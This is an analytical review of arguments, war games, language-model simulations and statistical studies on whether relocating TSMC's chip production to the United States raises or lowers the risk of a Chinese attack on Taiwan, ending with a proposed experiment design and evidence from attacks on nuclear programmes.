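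Lyle Goldstein (2026), in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, welcomes the investment in the Arizona fabs but worries that it will draw the United States into a war. He warns that it could give America a sizeable economic interest in protecting Taiwan, and might even come to look like "a large bribe" to secure that protection. Goldstein does not think that guarding TSMC's plants in Taiwan could justify military intervention against a nuclear power. The Stimson Center also expects cooperation on chips to deepen America's interest in Taiwan's security, but thinks this would be good.

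Both sides may be right about different periods. While the Arizona fabs depend on Taiwan's packaging plants and researchers, each new fab increases what the United States would lose in a war over the island, but once the fabs can operate without Taiwan, they reduce that loss. America's motive to defend Taiwan might therefore be unusually strong during the transition, which is also when China would have the most reason to strike early. That would offset some of the danger of an early attack, provided that Chinese leaders noticed and believed it.

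*Trump's Taiwan Gamble* (Messingschlager, 2026) considers two ways China might respond to the trade deal that the United States and Taiwan reached in January 2026. The deal could deter China by giving more Americans a stake in Taiwan's security. But it also ties that security to tariffs and investment quotas, which might suggest to Beijing that American support is negotiable. Beijing might then conclude that a limited blockade would lead Washington to press Taipei for concessions, even if it did not expect the United States to abandon the island.

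### Taiwan as a target

*Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025), an article by two researchers at Washington think tanks, makes the fullest argument that China might attack Taiwan early. Its starting point is that America's narrow lead in AI depends on chips made almost entirely in Taiwan. Export controls have cut China off from the best of these chips, so it would lose less than before if production stopped. If Chinese leaders came to fear that the United States was close to an insurmountable advantage, they could take Taiwan and slow American AI at the same time.

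Moving chip fabrication out of Taiwan limits how long China could benefit in the AI race from attacking the island. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubted that the United States could become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. China would gain most by attacking before then, while the disruption would still hold the United States back long enough for China to catch up.

Xi Jinping, China's leader, has ordered the armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. A Communist Party congress late that year may be his last as leader, and the United States and Taiwan both hold presidential elections in 2028. The order does not mean Xi has decided to attack, and Messingschlager treats 2027 as a planning benchmark rather than a prediction.

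Powers-Riggs and Bresnick have good evidence that a lack of chips hurts Chinese developers. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that China had limited computing power, and DeepSeek had to delay a model because it did not have enough. But they have no evidence that anyone in Beijing has considered attacking Taiwan for this reason. They expect politics to remain the main influence on China's decision, and they list several reasons for Xi to wait, including a weak economy, corruption in the armed forces and a lack of recent combat experience.

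Chip production may also be leaving Taiwan too slowly to put much pressure on China to attack soon. Taiwan's government forecasts only a slow shift of capacity to the United States, and the Stimson Center considers American fabs unlikely to replace Taiwanese production in the foreseeable future. If the fabs in Taiwan will still be worth attacking in 2032, the Arizona fabs do not force China to attack in 2028. China might still feel forced to attack in 2028 if it expected the United States to gain a decisive lead in AI by 2032. Cancelling the Arizona fabs would not remove that pressure, because it would come from progress in AI.

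*AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, a February 2025 article by Ben Thompson in his technology newsletter Stratechery, makes a version of the argument that does not involve relocation. Thompson argues that China has had good reason to be patient because its military and industrial advantages grow every year, but that the prospect of American AI with real military uses changes this. If China cannot get such AI and the United States needs Taiwan to make it, he thinks China's prudent choice is to move "sooner rather than later".

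He goes further in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, published in January 2026. The United States briefly had a monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945, but AI depends on factories that Chinese missiles could easily destroy without an invasion. He argues that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be "taking TSMC off of the board".

This argument has a timing problem. By the time the United States had such an AI system, it would also have the chips to run it, and those would keep working after the fabs were gone. China would have to strike earlier, when it was less sure that the American lead would be decisive.

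A missile strike on the fabs would also be a poor way to pursue China's main goal. It could start a war with the United States without giving Beijing control of Taiwan, and it would probably turn even more Taiwanese against unification. Slowing American AI therefore makes more sense as an extra benefit of an invasion China already wanted, which is roughly how Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe it.

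Thompson's argument about older chips has had less attention. He argues that Intel is only a few years behind TSMC at the leading edge, but that American companies abandoned many older kinds of manufacturing long ago. Taiwan has the largest market share in these cheap chips, which go into cars, appliances and also AI servers. China is building its own fabs for them, so each year a halt in Taiwan's production would hurt China less, while it would hurt the United States as much as before. Moving only the most advanced production to Arizona would leave China with this incentive to disrupt Taiwan's output, so Thompson wants the American government to subsidise older kinds of fab as well.

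### Export controls and China's stake in TSMC

TSMC was supposed to shield Taiwan because both China and the United States needed it. When the United States barred Huawei from using TSMC in 2020, Thompson warned that cutting China off would weaken this deterrent. He thinks this has now happened, because China is learning to manage with SMIC's chips while the American AI industry depends completely on Taiwan.

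His remedy is to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei have its own chips made at TSMC, while the United States closes the loopholes in its controls on chipmaking equipment. A country that buys the equipment can eventually make its own chips instead of continuing to buy them. Under his plan, China would need TSMC again and would have more to lose by attacking Taiwan. Copeland recommended a similar combination in 2022, for similar reasons.

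Thompson admits that this would "unleash" China in AI, which is what the controls are meant to prevent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. They disagree partly about which danger is greater. If AI can give one country a decisive military advantage, selling the chips helps China get it, but refusing to sell them gives China a reason to attack TSMC. If it can't, selling is fairly safe, but China also has little reason to attack.

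China might not accept the bargain. Thompson expects Huawei to choose TSMC's better chips if it can get them, and he is probably right. But the Chinese government has spent years trying to escape this kind of dependence, and it probably wouldn't stop supporting SMIC just because Washington changed its policy.

The US government has often changed its policy on chip exports. Pham and Scholten note that it lifted restrictions on chip-design software in July 2025 and began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip case by case in January 2026. It later cleared sales to about ten Chinese companies. In November it restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. If China's leaders expect the supply to stop again, current sales give them little reason for restraint.

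The controls have also removed only part of China's stake in Taiwan's chip industry. They cover advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, but Chinese factories still use huge numbers of ordinary Taiwanese chips, so a shutdown of Taiwan's fabs would badly hurt China's wider economy.

### Politics and the military balance

Many China specialists think the shield and target arguments both exaggerate the importance of chips. Christopher McCallion of Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, calls captured fabs a "hollow prize". The fighting might damage them, many engineers might leave or refuse to cooperate, and the United States and its allies would stop supplying machines and materials. He also considers the shield a weak deterrent, because Beijing might accept enormous economic costs if it thought it was about to lose its chance of unification.

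The Council on Foreign Relations article *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* reaches a similar conclusion. China wanted Taiwan long before the island made chips. If Taiwan formally declared independence, China would almost certainly attack, whatever the damage to its economy.

In *Broken Nest*, a US Army War College podcast, Cliff (2022) explains why economic arguments might fail to move Chinese leaders. China already had most of the practical benefits of unification, since people, goods and money crossed the strait fairly freely. The remaining benefits were largely symbolic. Recovering lost territory is one of the Communist Party's claims to legitimacy, and a leader who seemed to have lost Taiwan for good could be removed.

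Roy gives two examples of China putting political control ahead of money. In the early 1980s, many observers expected Beijing to let Britain keep running Hong Kong because the city was so profitable, but China took it back in 1997. In 1989, the government crushed the protests in and around Tiananmen Square even though sanctions were likely. Both examples support Roy's view of the party's priorities, but neither involved a war with another great power, so they do not show how much economic damage Beijing would accept over Taiwan.

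The "hollow prize" argument is a good reason to doubt that China would invade in order to run the fabs itself. But Thompson and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think China might want to stop the United States from getting the chips, and the argument doesn't rule that out, because ruining the fabs would be enough.

The sceptics still allow that chips may have some effect. The Council on Foreign Relations accepts that they discourage war by making it more expensive. China has wanted Taiwan since 1949, so that wish alone cannot explain why it would attack in one year and not another. If political events brought its leaders close to a decision, chips could still affect the timing.

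A change in the military balance could matter more. A Brookings paper (2026) finds signs that some American policymakers doubt the United States could defeat an invasion of Taiwan. It quotes the admission in the 2025 National Security Strategy that American forces need allies' help to maintain the capabilities to deter China along the island chain that includes Taiwan.

In *Broken Nest*, the article the podcast discusses, McKinney and Harris (2021) thought China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with connections in the navy told them that China aimed to succeed within 14 hours and expected the Americans and Japanese to need 24 hours to respond. Cliff disagrees that China was already capable of this, and 14 hours sounds more like an aspiration than a forecast. But if Chinese leaders believed they could win before help arrived, the number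 of fabs in Arizona would probably matter little to them.

McCallion wants the United States to ease tensions with Beijing and use the time to build fabs at home or in allied countries. He warned that American military build-ups could lead China to attack before its chance passes, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's argument implies that new fabs could do the same. McCallion's advice is consistent with his warning if, as he believes, China cares much more about the military balance than about chips.

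### Destroying the fabs in a war

Some American strategists want to make sure that China would gain nothing by capturing TSMC. McKinney and Harris wanted to deter an invasion of Taiwan without threatening a war between nuclear powers. Their main proposal was a plan to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded, at a time when China produced only about 6% of the chips it used.

The threat works only if Chinese leaders believe it. A Taiwanese government losing a war might well hesitate to destroy an industry that produces about a fifth of the island's income. McKinney and Harris therefore suggested that an invasion should trigger the destruction automatically. They also suggested plans to evacuate the engineers and to fire missiles at SMIC's fab in Shanghai. As a precedent, they cited Sweden, which threatened during the Second World War to wreck its own iron mines if Germany invaded. They also wanted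 Washington to reassure Beijing that it would not support Taiwanese independence, so that China would give up less by not invading.

Eric Chan of the US Air Force replied that losing the chips would add little to the damage that any war over Taiwan would do to China, and Cliff agrees. China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year, nearly 5% of its economy, and it would probably lose them in a war whatever happened to the chips.

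Destroying the fabs may also be unnecessary. The Council on Foreign Relations argues in *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* that the United States could stop the fabs from running by banning American companies from servicing the equipment. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, likewise told legislators in October 2022 that even if China owned TSMC, "this golden hen will not be able to lay a golden egg," Taiwan News reported. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced lithography machines remotely. Another advantage of disabling the machines is that their owners might be able to restart them if the invasion failed.

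Taiwanese leaders have reacted angrily to American proposals to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invades. In May 2023 Seth Moulton, a US congressman, suggested warning China that the United States would "blow up TSMC" in an invasion. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, answered that this would cost the world economy about $2 trillion in the first year. Taiwan's defence minister at the time, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said the armed forces would not tolerate anyone bombing the island's facilities, according to Taiwan News. Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors ‘destroying TSMC’ fabs if China invades Taiwan* reports that Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, had also favoured destroying the fabs rather than letting China take them, and did not want to leave the decision to Taiwan.

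Such talk helps Chinese propagandists. In March 2023 China's foreign minister accused the United States of secretly preparing a "plan for the destruction of Taiwan". *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, published in The National Interest, also objects that Taiwan's own forces would need the chips to make missiles during a war, and proposes threatening China with a chip embargo instead.

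A threat to destroy the fabs might deter a government that wanted to use them, but not one that wanted to deprive the United States of chips. Carrying out the threat would destroy the fabs without China having to attack them. McKinney and Harris made their proposal in 2021, when fewer people expected AI to decide the balance of power. It now looks weakest in the situation Thompson fears most, where China's aim is to cut off the American chip supply.

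Relocation would make an American threat to destroy Taiwan's fabs more believable, because the United States would lose less by carrying it out. But Taiwan would find the threat no more attractive. If the United States made it while having ten fabs in Arizona, the Taiwanese government would have good reason to wonder whether the United States still intended to defend the island.

### What Chinese and Taiwanese officials say

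Chinese officials publicly object to TSMC's move abroad. On 2 December 2026, a reporter asked China's Taiwan Affairs Office, which handles government policy on the island, about TSMC's reported plan to invest $22.6 billion in Texas. Its spokesperson, Zhu Fenglian, called the transfer of advanced capacity an inevitable step in the hollowing out of Taiwan's chip industry, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. Zhu accused the island's ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) of acting as a cash machine for American manufacturing.

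Another spokesperson, Chen Binhua, had said in July that the DPP was using TSMC's American investment as a "token of allegiance" to win support for independence, according to Global Times' *Taiwan island’s DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island’s competitive industries* (2026). Chen was answering a question about fears that TSMC was turning into "USMC". Politicians from the Kuomintang, Taiwan's main opposition party, have made the same joke. Both spokespeople seem to be mainly addressing Taiwanese voters.

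They describe relocation as a loss for Taiwan. Neither says that China would lose leverage over the United States or threatens a response. This is weak evidence against the shrinking-window argument. A government that wanted to stop the move would have some reason to threaten consequences in public, but one planning a surprise attack would keep quiet.

China also has leverage because chipmakers use its rare earths. After reports in October that TSMC was looking for alternatives, mainland spokesperson Chen Binhua said China's controls were meant to "regulate exports", not prohibit them (Global Times, *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives*, 2026). An export ban could disrupt production, at least until TSMC found other suppliers. It would be easier to reverse than an attack and much less likely to start a war, so if China wanted to slow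 American AI, it would have good reason to try a ban first.

Taiwan's government wants TSMC to expand abroad without making the island dispensable. When TSMC pledged another $100 billion to the United States in July 2026, the Cabinet promised to work to keep the company's most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). Deputy foreign minister Francois Wu had earlier told AFP that Taiwan lacked the land, water and energy for all the fabs customers wanted. TRT World's *Taiwan plans to keep 'most advanced' chip production on home soil* quotes him as saying that the best way to protect the industry was to "prevent the war", not to move fabs abroad. He also expected the United States and Europe to respond to an attack because their own interests, including chips, would be at stake.

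Relying on the chip industry as a shield would be risky. McCallion suspects that belief in the shield has contributed to Taiwan's low defence spending, although the government has since raised it. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2026) calls the shield a dangerous "mirage". If the sceptics are right that chips do little to deter China, Taiwan would be safer spending more on defence than focusing on which generation of chip TSMC makes in Arizona.

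Chinese officials say much less about whether AI could change the balance of power. When asked about reports that Taiwan might criminalise unauthorised exports of AI chips to the mainland, the official spokesperson Chen Binhua said that China was making continuous breakthroughs in chips and AI and that its open-source models were succeeding. Global Times' *DPP authorities’ judicial abuse to undermine cross-Straits AI industrial chains* reports that he then invited Taiwanese companies to invest on the mainland. These remarks are weak evidence of what China's leaders believe, because a spokesperson would be unlikely to admit that the country was falling dangerously behind.

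In August 2025, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought it debatable whether Xi and other top leaders expected artificial general intelligence soon. China seemed to be concentrating on practical uses of AI, such as robotics, and Beijing may have been betting that American predictions were exaggerated. AI has advanced a great deal since then. They warned that rapid progress in American laboratories, further export controls and alarming speeches in Washington could all make Chinese leaders reconsider. Outsiders might not find out about such a change, because the political system is so closed.

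## War games, experiments and simulations

Researchers cannot watch Chinese or American leaders decide whether to attack a rival's chip supply, so they have given the decision to other people, and to language models, in role-playing games and experiments. A single game can reveal a reason for war that nobody had considered. To find out whether relocation makes war more likely, researchers would have to run the same game many times and change only whether chip fabrication and cloud capacity had moved. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

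### Intelligence Rising

In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Three of them ran the games between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among possible AI advances. The teams commit to their choices at the same time, sometimes in secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, based partly on each team's scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

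In around a third of the most recent games, compute was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan, and the Chinese team invaded the island and seized TSMC's fabs. This significantly set back American companies, which could then get chips only from fabs outside Taiwan. In some games China got the captured fabs working again. But disrupting the chip supply tended to slow AI progress without stopping it, and what happened to Taiwan usually did not decide the game.

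"Around a third" is imprecise because the paper does not give the number of recent games. If China invaded in five of 15, for example, sampling error alone would make that result consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The facilitators also designed the game, and they wrote the paper from memory with the help of reports on 17 of the games.

The choice of players matters more. In 25 of the 43 games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. None of the in-person games was in China or Taiwan, and the facilitators noticed that their mainly American and European players were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. The players probably expect more from AI than most politicians do, which corresponds to a high q in the worked example.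 Their games are therefore better evidence of what leaders with such beliefs might do than of what Xi Jinping would do.

The rules made invading Taiwan attractive, though they did not require it. Teams had to be first or build up power to win, and play ended around the time the most advanced AI arrived, so a team that seized the fabs late in the game would not face years of sanctions. The designers also deliberately made AI advance faster than they expected it to in reality. The facilitator decided whether captured fabs could run again, which most of the experts on Taiwan's chip industry doubt. The facilitator also decided how much a lost chip supply slowed each team, so the finding that it slowed AI without stopping it partly reflects the designers' own view. That view is reasonable because installed chips keep running.

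All the games assumed that TSMC would begin production in Arizona in 2026 or 2027, so there are no games without relocation for comparison. The paper does not report whether the Chinese teams invaded before or after the Arizona fabs opened, which would be useful to know.

Some other patterns bear on relocation indirectly. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from completing its AI. The facilitators came to think that an agreement guaranteeing each state's autonomy afterwards was critical, which is close to Fearon's commitment problem. But when a facilitator secretly asked the parties to an AI treaty whether they would comply, at least one usually cheated.

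The facilitators also found that building up military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power, perhaps because teams built up their militaries in public but could develop cyber power in secret. A new fab is also very public, so rivals at least don't have to guess whether one is being built.

### A shield that delays failure

The closest thing to an experiment on the silicon shield is *Taiwanese Silicon Shield* (Harris, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from Salve Regina University. Harris added a chip industry to SIGNAL, a war game about military posturing and nuclear escalation. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, the University of California, Berkeley and other institutions developed the original game, which Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues describe in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL*. The developers designed it for experiments in which they could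 change one condition and compare the results. They have used it to study how low-yield nuclear weapons affect escalation, as some of them recount on the defence website War on the Rocks.

Harris's version tests the effect of a consolidated site that makes semiconductors. The site significantly affected military posturing and nuclear escalation. It delayed the failure of deterrence but made failure more likely in later rounds. Harris argues that dependence on the site raises the stakes, so countries may feel compelled to use force to secure the chips or deny them to someone else.

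If this is right, the shield gains time but increases the danger later, and a country might do well to move its fabs during the quiet period. But Harris calls the analysis preliminary, and the dissertation's abstract gives neither a sample size nor a significance test. The pattern could appear even if the shield never made anyone more aggressive.

Suppose that without a shield, deterrence fails in 30% of the games still at peace in each round, and that a shield cuts this to 10% in the first two rounds but has no effect after that. These figures are invented, not Harris's. Out of 100 games with a shield and 100 without, the number that fail in each round would be:

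| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the shield | 30 | 21 | 15 | 10 | 7 | 83 |
| With the shield | 10 | 9 | 24 | 17 | 12 | 72 |

The last three rounds have 53 failures with the shield and 32 without it, because more of the shielded games are still at peace when round three begins. The shield only helps here, but someone who counted failures by round would wrongly conclude that it becomes dangerous in the later rounds.

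The remedy is to compare only games that have reached the same round in peace, but even that comparison may be biased. Without a shield, the most aggressive groups of players go to war early and drop out, leaving unusually peaceful groups. With a shield, more of the aggressive groups are still playing in round four, and their later wars would look like an effect of the shield.

Telling players which round is the last could also distort the results. An attacker in that round has no future chip income to lose, so the shield stops working for a reason that has no counterpart in real life. Researchers can avoid this by ending each game after a random number of rounds.

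Until Harris's round-by-round results rule out these explanations, the finding remains a hypothesis. It also concerns having a concentrated site, whereas relocation would reduce that concentration during the game, in view of the players.

### Games about preventive attack

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game in which the United States and China compete to develop AGI. The researchers want to know when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress, how beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

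These are almost exactly the questions that the theory of preventive war leaves open. But RAND describes Breakwater's results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, and its summary does not report how many people played or how often anyone attacked. The questions it lists do not include the location of compute, although the game would be a natural place to add it.

An earlier series of RAND exercises gives some support to the idea that beliefs matter. In a scenario called Two Moonshots, participants advised the American government. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that those who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. The exercises did not assign these beliefs at random, so hawkish participants may have been more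 inclined to see AGI that way.

The best model for a proper test comes from nuclear strategy. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a war game with 580 players to test rival hypotheses about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. They varied whether a team could hack its opponent's system and whether its own was vulnerable. Teams that could hack the opponent's system were overconfident and planned more aggressive attacks on the opponent's forces. This was a greater danger than fear of being hacked, which did not create an immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first.

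This finding is mildly reassuring about Schelling's reciprocal fear, but less reassuring about MAIM, which depends on states being able to sabotage one another. However, the study was about nuclear forces, and players may be bolder or more careful when the targets are data centres.

### Language models as governments

Games with human players are expensive, so some researchers have replaced the players with AI. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) mainly tests how well language models predict the effects of government policies. In one case study, models played 13 actors affected by the October 2022 US chip export controls, including the US and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers, TSMC and Taiwan. The researchers based each actor on its public record.

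The actors first spent ten rounds trying to persuade one another, but they rarely changed position. They did so once in 370 opportunities when the language model was DeepSeek-V3, and 13 times in 390 when it was Qwen2.5-72B. The Chinese government's agent supported keeping the American controls because they justified China's drive for self-reliance, and Taiwan's agent supported keeping them to protect Taiwan's silicon shield.

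In a second exercise, the agents could commit to joint projects. Over six rounds they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. Two rival construction programmes emerged. The Western programme included an Arizona fab closed to China and a packaging line shared by the United States and Taiwan, while the Chinese one included a $50 billion national chip fund and a $20 billion fund for Chinese accelerators. TSMC, the European Union and the other actors in between mostly sided with the West.

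When the researchers then told each agent to include a rival partner, 37 of 72 coalitions did so. The agents agreed on a class of less powerful chips that both sides could verify and trade, and on joint research into older kinds of chip, but they did not trade the most advanced chips. Le and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the instruction and do not treat it as a finding about the world. Because one sentence changed the result this much, the experiment is a poor guide to how governments would behave.

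Both models may also have partly recalled the two rival programmes from their training text, which ran to about 2024. By then, TSMC was building in Arizona and China had set up a real chip fund of nearly $48 billion. Splitting the work among separate agents did not make predictions more accurate either. When the researchers asked who would gain or lose from a policy, a single model considering all the actors together scored 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.65 for separate agents and 0.70 for agents that talked for three rounds.

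GPS-Bench also can't show whether rival supply chains lead to war, because it sorts responses to a policy into 15 kinds, such as building, lobbying and restricting, and none of them is attacking. It does illustrate how relocation can become part of a wider division into blocs.

Language models can play war games that do allow attacks. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) used AI players to simulate a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries. They complain that most of the supposedly analytic war games they reviewed had too few controls and did not properly measure statistical significance. AI players make it easy to repeat a game often enough to fix this. But a thousand runs of one model give a precise estimate of only that model's behavior, and a cabinet may behave quite differently.

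### Taiwan games with the fabs left in place

Several war games about Taiwan have included its chip industry, but none seems to have varied where the fabs are.

The American think tank CNAS (2022) ran the game closest to this question, with American, Chinese and Taiwanese teams. It began with a disruption that caused a global shortage of leading-edge chips. The Taiwanese team wanted to keep the island dominant in chipmaking because it saw this dominance as protection. When the American team tried to bring Taiwan's chip engineers to the United States for their safety, the Taiwanese team resisted because it feared losing their skills. Martijn Rasser, who worked on the study, concluded that chipmaking should eventually be spread across more countries and that Taiwan would have to be persuaded. The game was a single exercise, but it illustrated that the place hosting the fabs can slow their relocation,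 a practical obstacle that the models of preventive war leave out.

RAND held a tabletop exercise on Taiwan's chip dominance with people from the US executive and legislative branches. FDD (2025), another American think tank, gamed an energy crisis in which Taiwan might gradually have to close factories, and the world would lose most of its advanced chips. That exercise shows how the fabs could stop without anyone attacking them. In a July 2026 war game about a Taiwan crisis, members of Congress had to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*).

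The best-known Taiwan war game is a CSIS study of a Chinese amphibious invasion, published in January 2023. DIGITIMES later revisited the study with the chip industry in mind. The location of fabs affects stability mainly through its effect on China's decision to invade, and the game starts after that decision has been made. It can therefore help show who would win, but not whether moving fabs or cloud capacity would make an AI compute race more or less stable.

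Simulations can change one factor at a time. A Heritage Foundation simulation of a war between the United States and China compared otherwise similar scenarios with different nuclear arsenals. China used nuclear weapons first in about 15% of the baseline runs and about 10% of those in which the United States had more short-range nuclear weapons. These percentages depend on the designers' assumptions, so a similar simulation with the fabs in different places would mostly reflect what its designers already believed about them.

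### An experiment on relocation

A direct test would use human players and a single scenario. Blue, a fictional country, leads in AI and gets 90% of its new chips from an island that its rival, Red, claims. Both countries have nuclear weapons. In each game, a team of three people plays Red's leaders, and a script controls Blue. Red can strike the island's fabs now, wait, or take a milder step such as sabotage.

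A computer would randomly assign each team to one of five schedules. In one, the island's share of Blue's chips stays at 90%. In the other four, it falls to either 70% or 40%, over one year or two. Red's team sees the schedule at the start. Its advisers also put the chance that Blue's lead in AI will prove decisive at either 40% or 60%, chosen at random, and say they will know after a year whether it will. This makes ten versions of the game.

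The numbers match those in the worked example, so we can use the theory to predict what Red should do in each version. The table gives the percentage of games in which Red should attack at some point, assuming that the cost of a strike is always 50 and that the island's share is 70% halfway through the slower fall to 40%.

| Island's share of Blue's chips | 40% chance of a decisive lead | 60% chance of a decisive lead |
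|---|---|---|
| Stays at 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Falls to 70% in one year | 40% | 60% |
| Falls to 70% in two years | 40% | 60% |
| Falls to 40% in one year | 0% | 100% |
| Falls to 40% in two years | 40% | 60% |

Every row averages 50% across the two beliefs. An experiment that did not account for beliefs could therefore show no effect of relocation, even if relocation caused some wars and prevented others.

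The briefing would describe the likely damage, sanctions and risk of nuclear war in words, using the same wording in every version. The players should not see the payoffs, because the experiment would then only test whether they can calculate. The results of each action would be set beforehand in a table, so that facilitators could not decide them on the spot. After the second year, each further year would have a fixed chance of being the last.

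The main comparison is between fast and slow moves, combining both sizes. The theory predicts attacks in 20% of fast games and 40% of slow ones at the lower belief, and in 80% and 60% at the higher belief. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level requires about 80 games on each side of the comparison. That means 40 games of each version, or 400 games and 1,200 players in total, about twice as many as Schneider and colleagues had. Real people would probably respond less neatly than the theory predicts, and if the gap were only ten points, each side would need about 360 games.

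Using single players instead of teams would cut the cost by two-thirds, but governments decide in groups, which may be more cautious or more reckless than individuals. A sensible compromise would be to run most of the games with students and some with officials or retired officers, to see whether the officials and officers choose differently from the students.

Besides attacks, researchers should record Red's spending on its own AI, which would show whether arms-race stability suffers while first-strike stability improves. They should also record the date of each attack, because a closing window of opportunity should lead to earlier attacks. Each team should state every year how likely it thinks a decisive lead is, since some teams will not believe their advisers.

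In the first round, the script fixes whether Blue defends the island, although moving its fabs might change that choice. In a second round, people could play Blue and make the choice themselves after moving the fabs.

Language models could play the game first, but only to expose loopholes in the rules and ambiguous wording in the briefing.

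## Past cases and statistics: relocation, chokepoints and preventive attack

Real leaders have faced decisions like the one in that experiment, though never over AI chips. Some bombed a rival's industry before the rival could protect it, and others planned such attacks but did not carry them out. Researchers cannot rerun these decisions with one condition changed, so they either compare many crises statistically or study a few closely.

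### Do chokepoints deter war?

Pham and Scholten base their advice against rebuilding the whole chip supply chain in America on their study of international crises, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). Most earlier research measured how much two countries trade. Pham and Scholten also examine what the countries trade, especially whether the goods depend on inputs from other countries. Unlike capturing an oil field, which gives an army the oil, capturing a chip factory gives it only one step of an international process.

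The study uses qualitative comparative analysis, which codes each crisis as having or lacking certain features, then looks for combinations of features that regularly accompany an outcome. Suppose 20 crises involved goods that depend on foreign inputs, and 18 of them ended without serious fighting (invented figures). The combination would have a "consistency" of 0.9. That number describes only those 20 crises. It is not an estimate of how many wars the supply chains prevented, because countries that make complicated goods together are often rich, and many are allies, which could also explain the lack of fighting. The study concludes that complex supply chains on the whole promote peace and that bringing production home can unintentionally harm it. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second is more of a stretch because it concerns what happens when a country leaves a supply chain.

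Pham and Scholten argue that if TSMC could make advanced chips using only Taiwanese inputs, China would have more reason to invade, because it could seize the fabs and run them. Taiwan's dependence on foreign tools therefore protects it as much as its fabs do. Even ASML's Dutch machines contain German lasers and optics. Pham and Scholten call this web of suppliers the "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers interlocked their shields.

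On this view, a TSMC fab in Arizona does little harm because it depends on the same foreign suppliers. A wholly Chinese supply chain seems a more immediate danger to Taiwan than a wholly American one, because Beijing is already paying for substitutes.

Pham and Scholten admit that their advice depends on when a war is likely. They assume the risk is spread over many years, which makes China's continued dependence worth more than a temporary technological lead. Someone who expected a few dangerous years followed by calm might prefer the lead. The testudo, like the "hollow prize" argument, matters less to a government that only wants to deprive America of chips. Such a government would still risk losing its own imports from the countries that supply TSMC.

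That worry depends on whether those countries would cut China off. In *Extended Trade Dependence, Alliance Network Centrality, and Conflict Initiation*, Li and Yang (2025) argue that trade with a target's allies deters an attacker only if the attacker believes the allies would carry out their threats. The Netherlands and Japan have no defence treaty with Taiwan, and their toolmakers earn a lot in China, so Beijing might doubt that the two countries would cut it off.

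There is also a case for some duplication. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* (2026) accepts that rivals can exploit dependence, and justifies narrow efforts to build spare capacity on that basis. A few fabs and a packaging plant in Arizona would fit that description better than trying to make everything in America.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes provide more direct evidence about preventive attack. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They found that states were more likely to do either if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had conflicting foreign policy interests.

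The coefficient for past violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If the model is a logistic regression, the usual choice for a yes-or-no outcome, a history of fighting multiplies the odds of an attack by e^2.845, or about 17. The 95% confidence interval is very wide, from about 2.4 to 124, because attacks are rare. The absolute risk stays small. If a pair of countries with no such history had a one in 10,000 chance of an attack each year, a seventeenfold increase would raise it to 0.17%.

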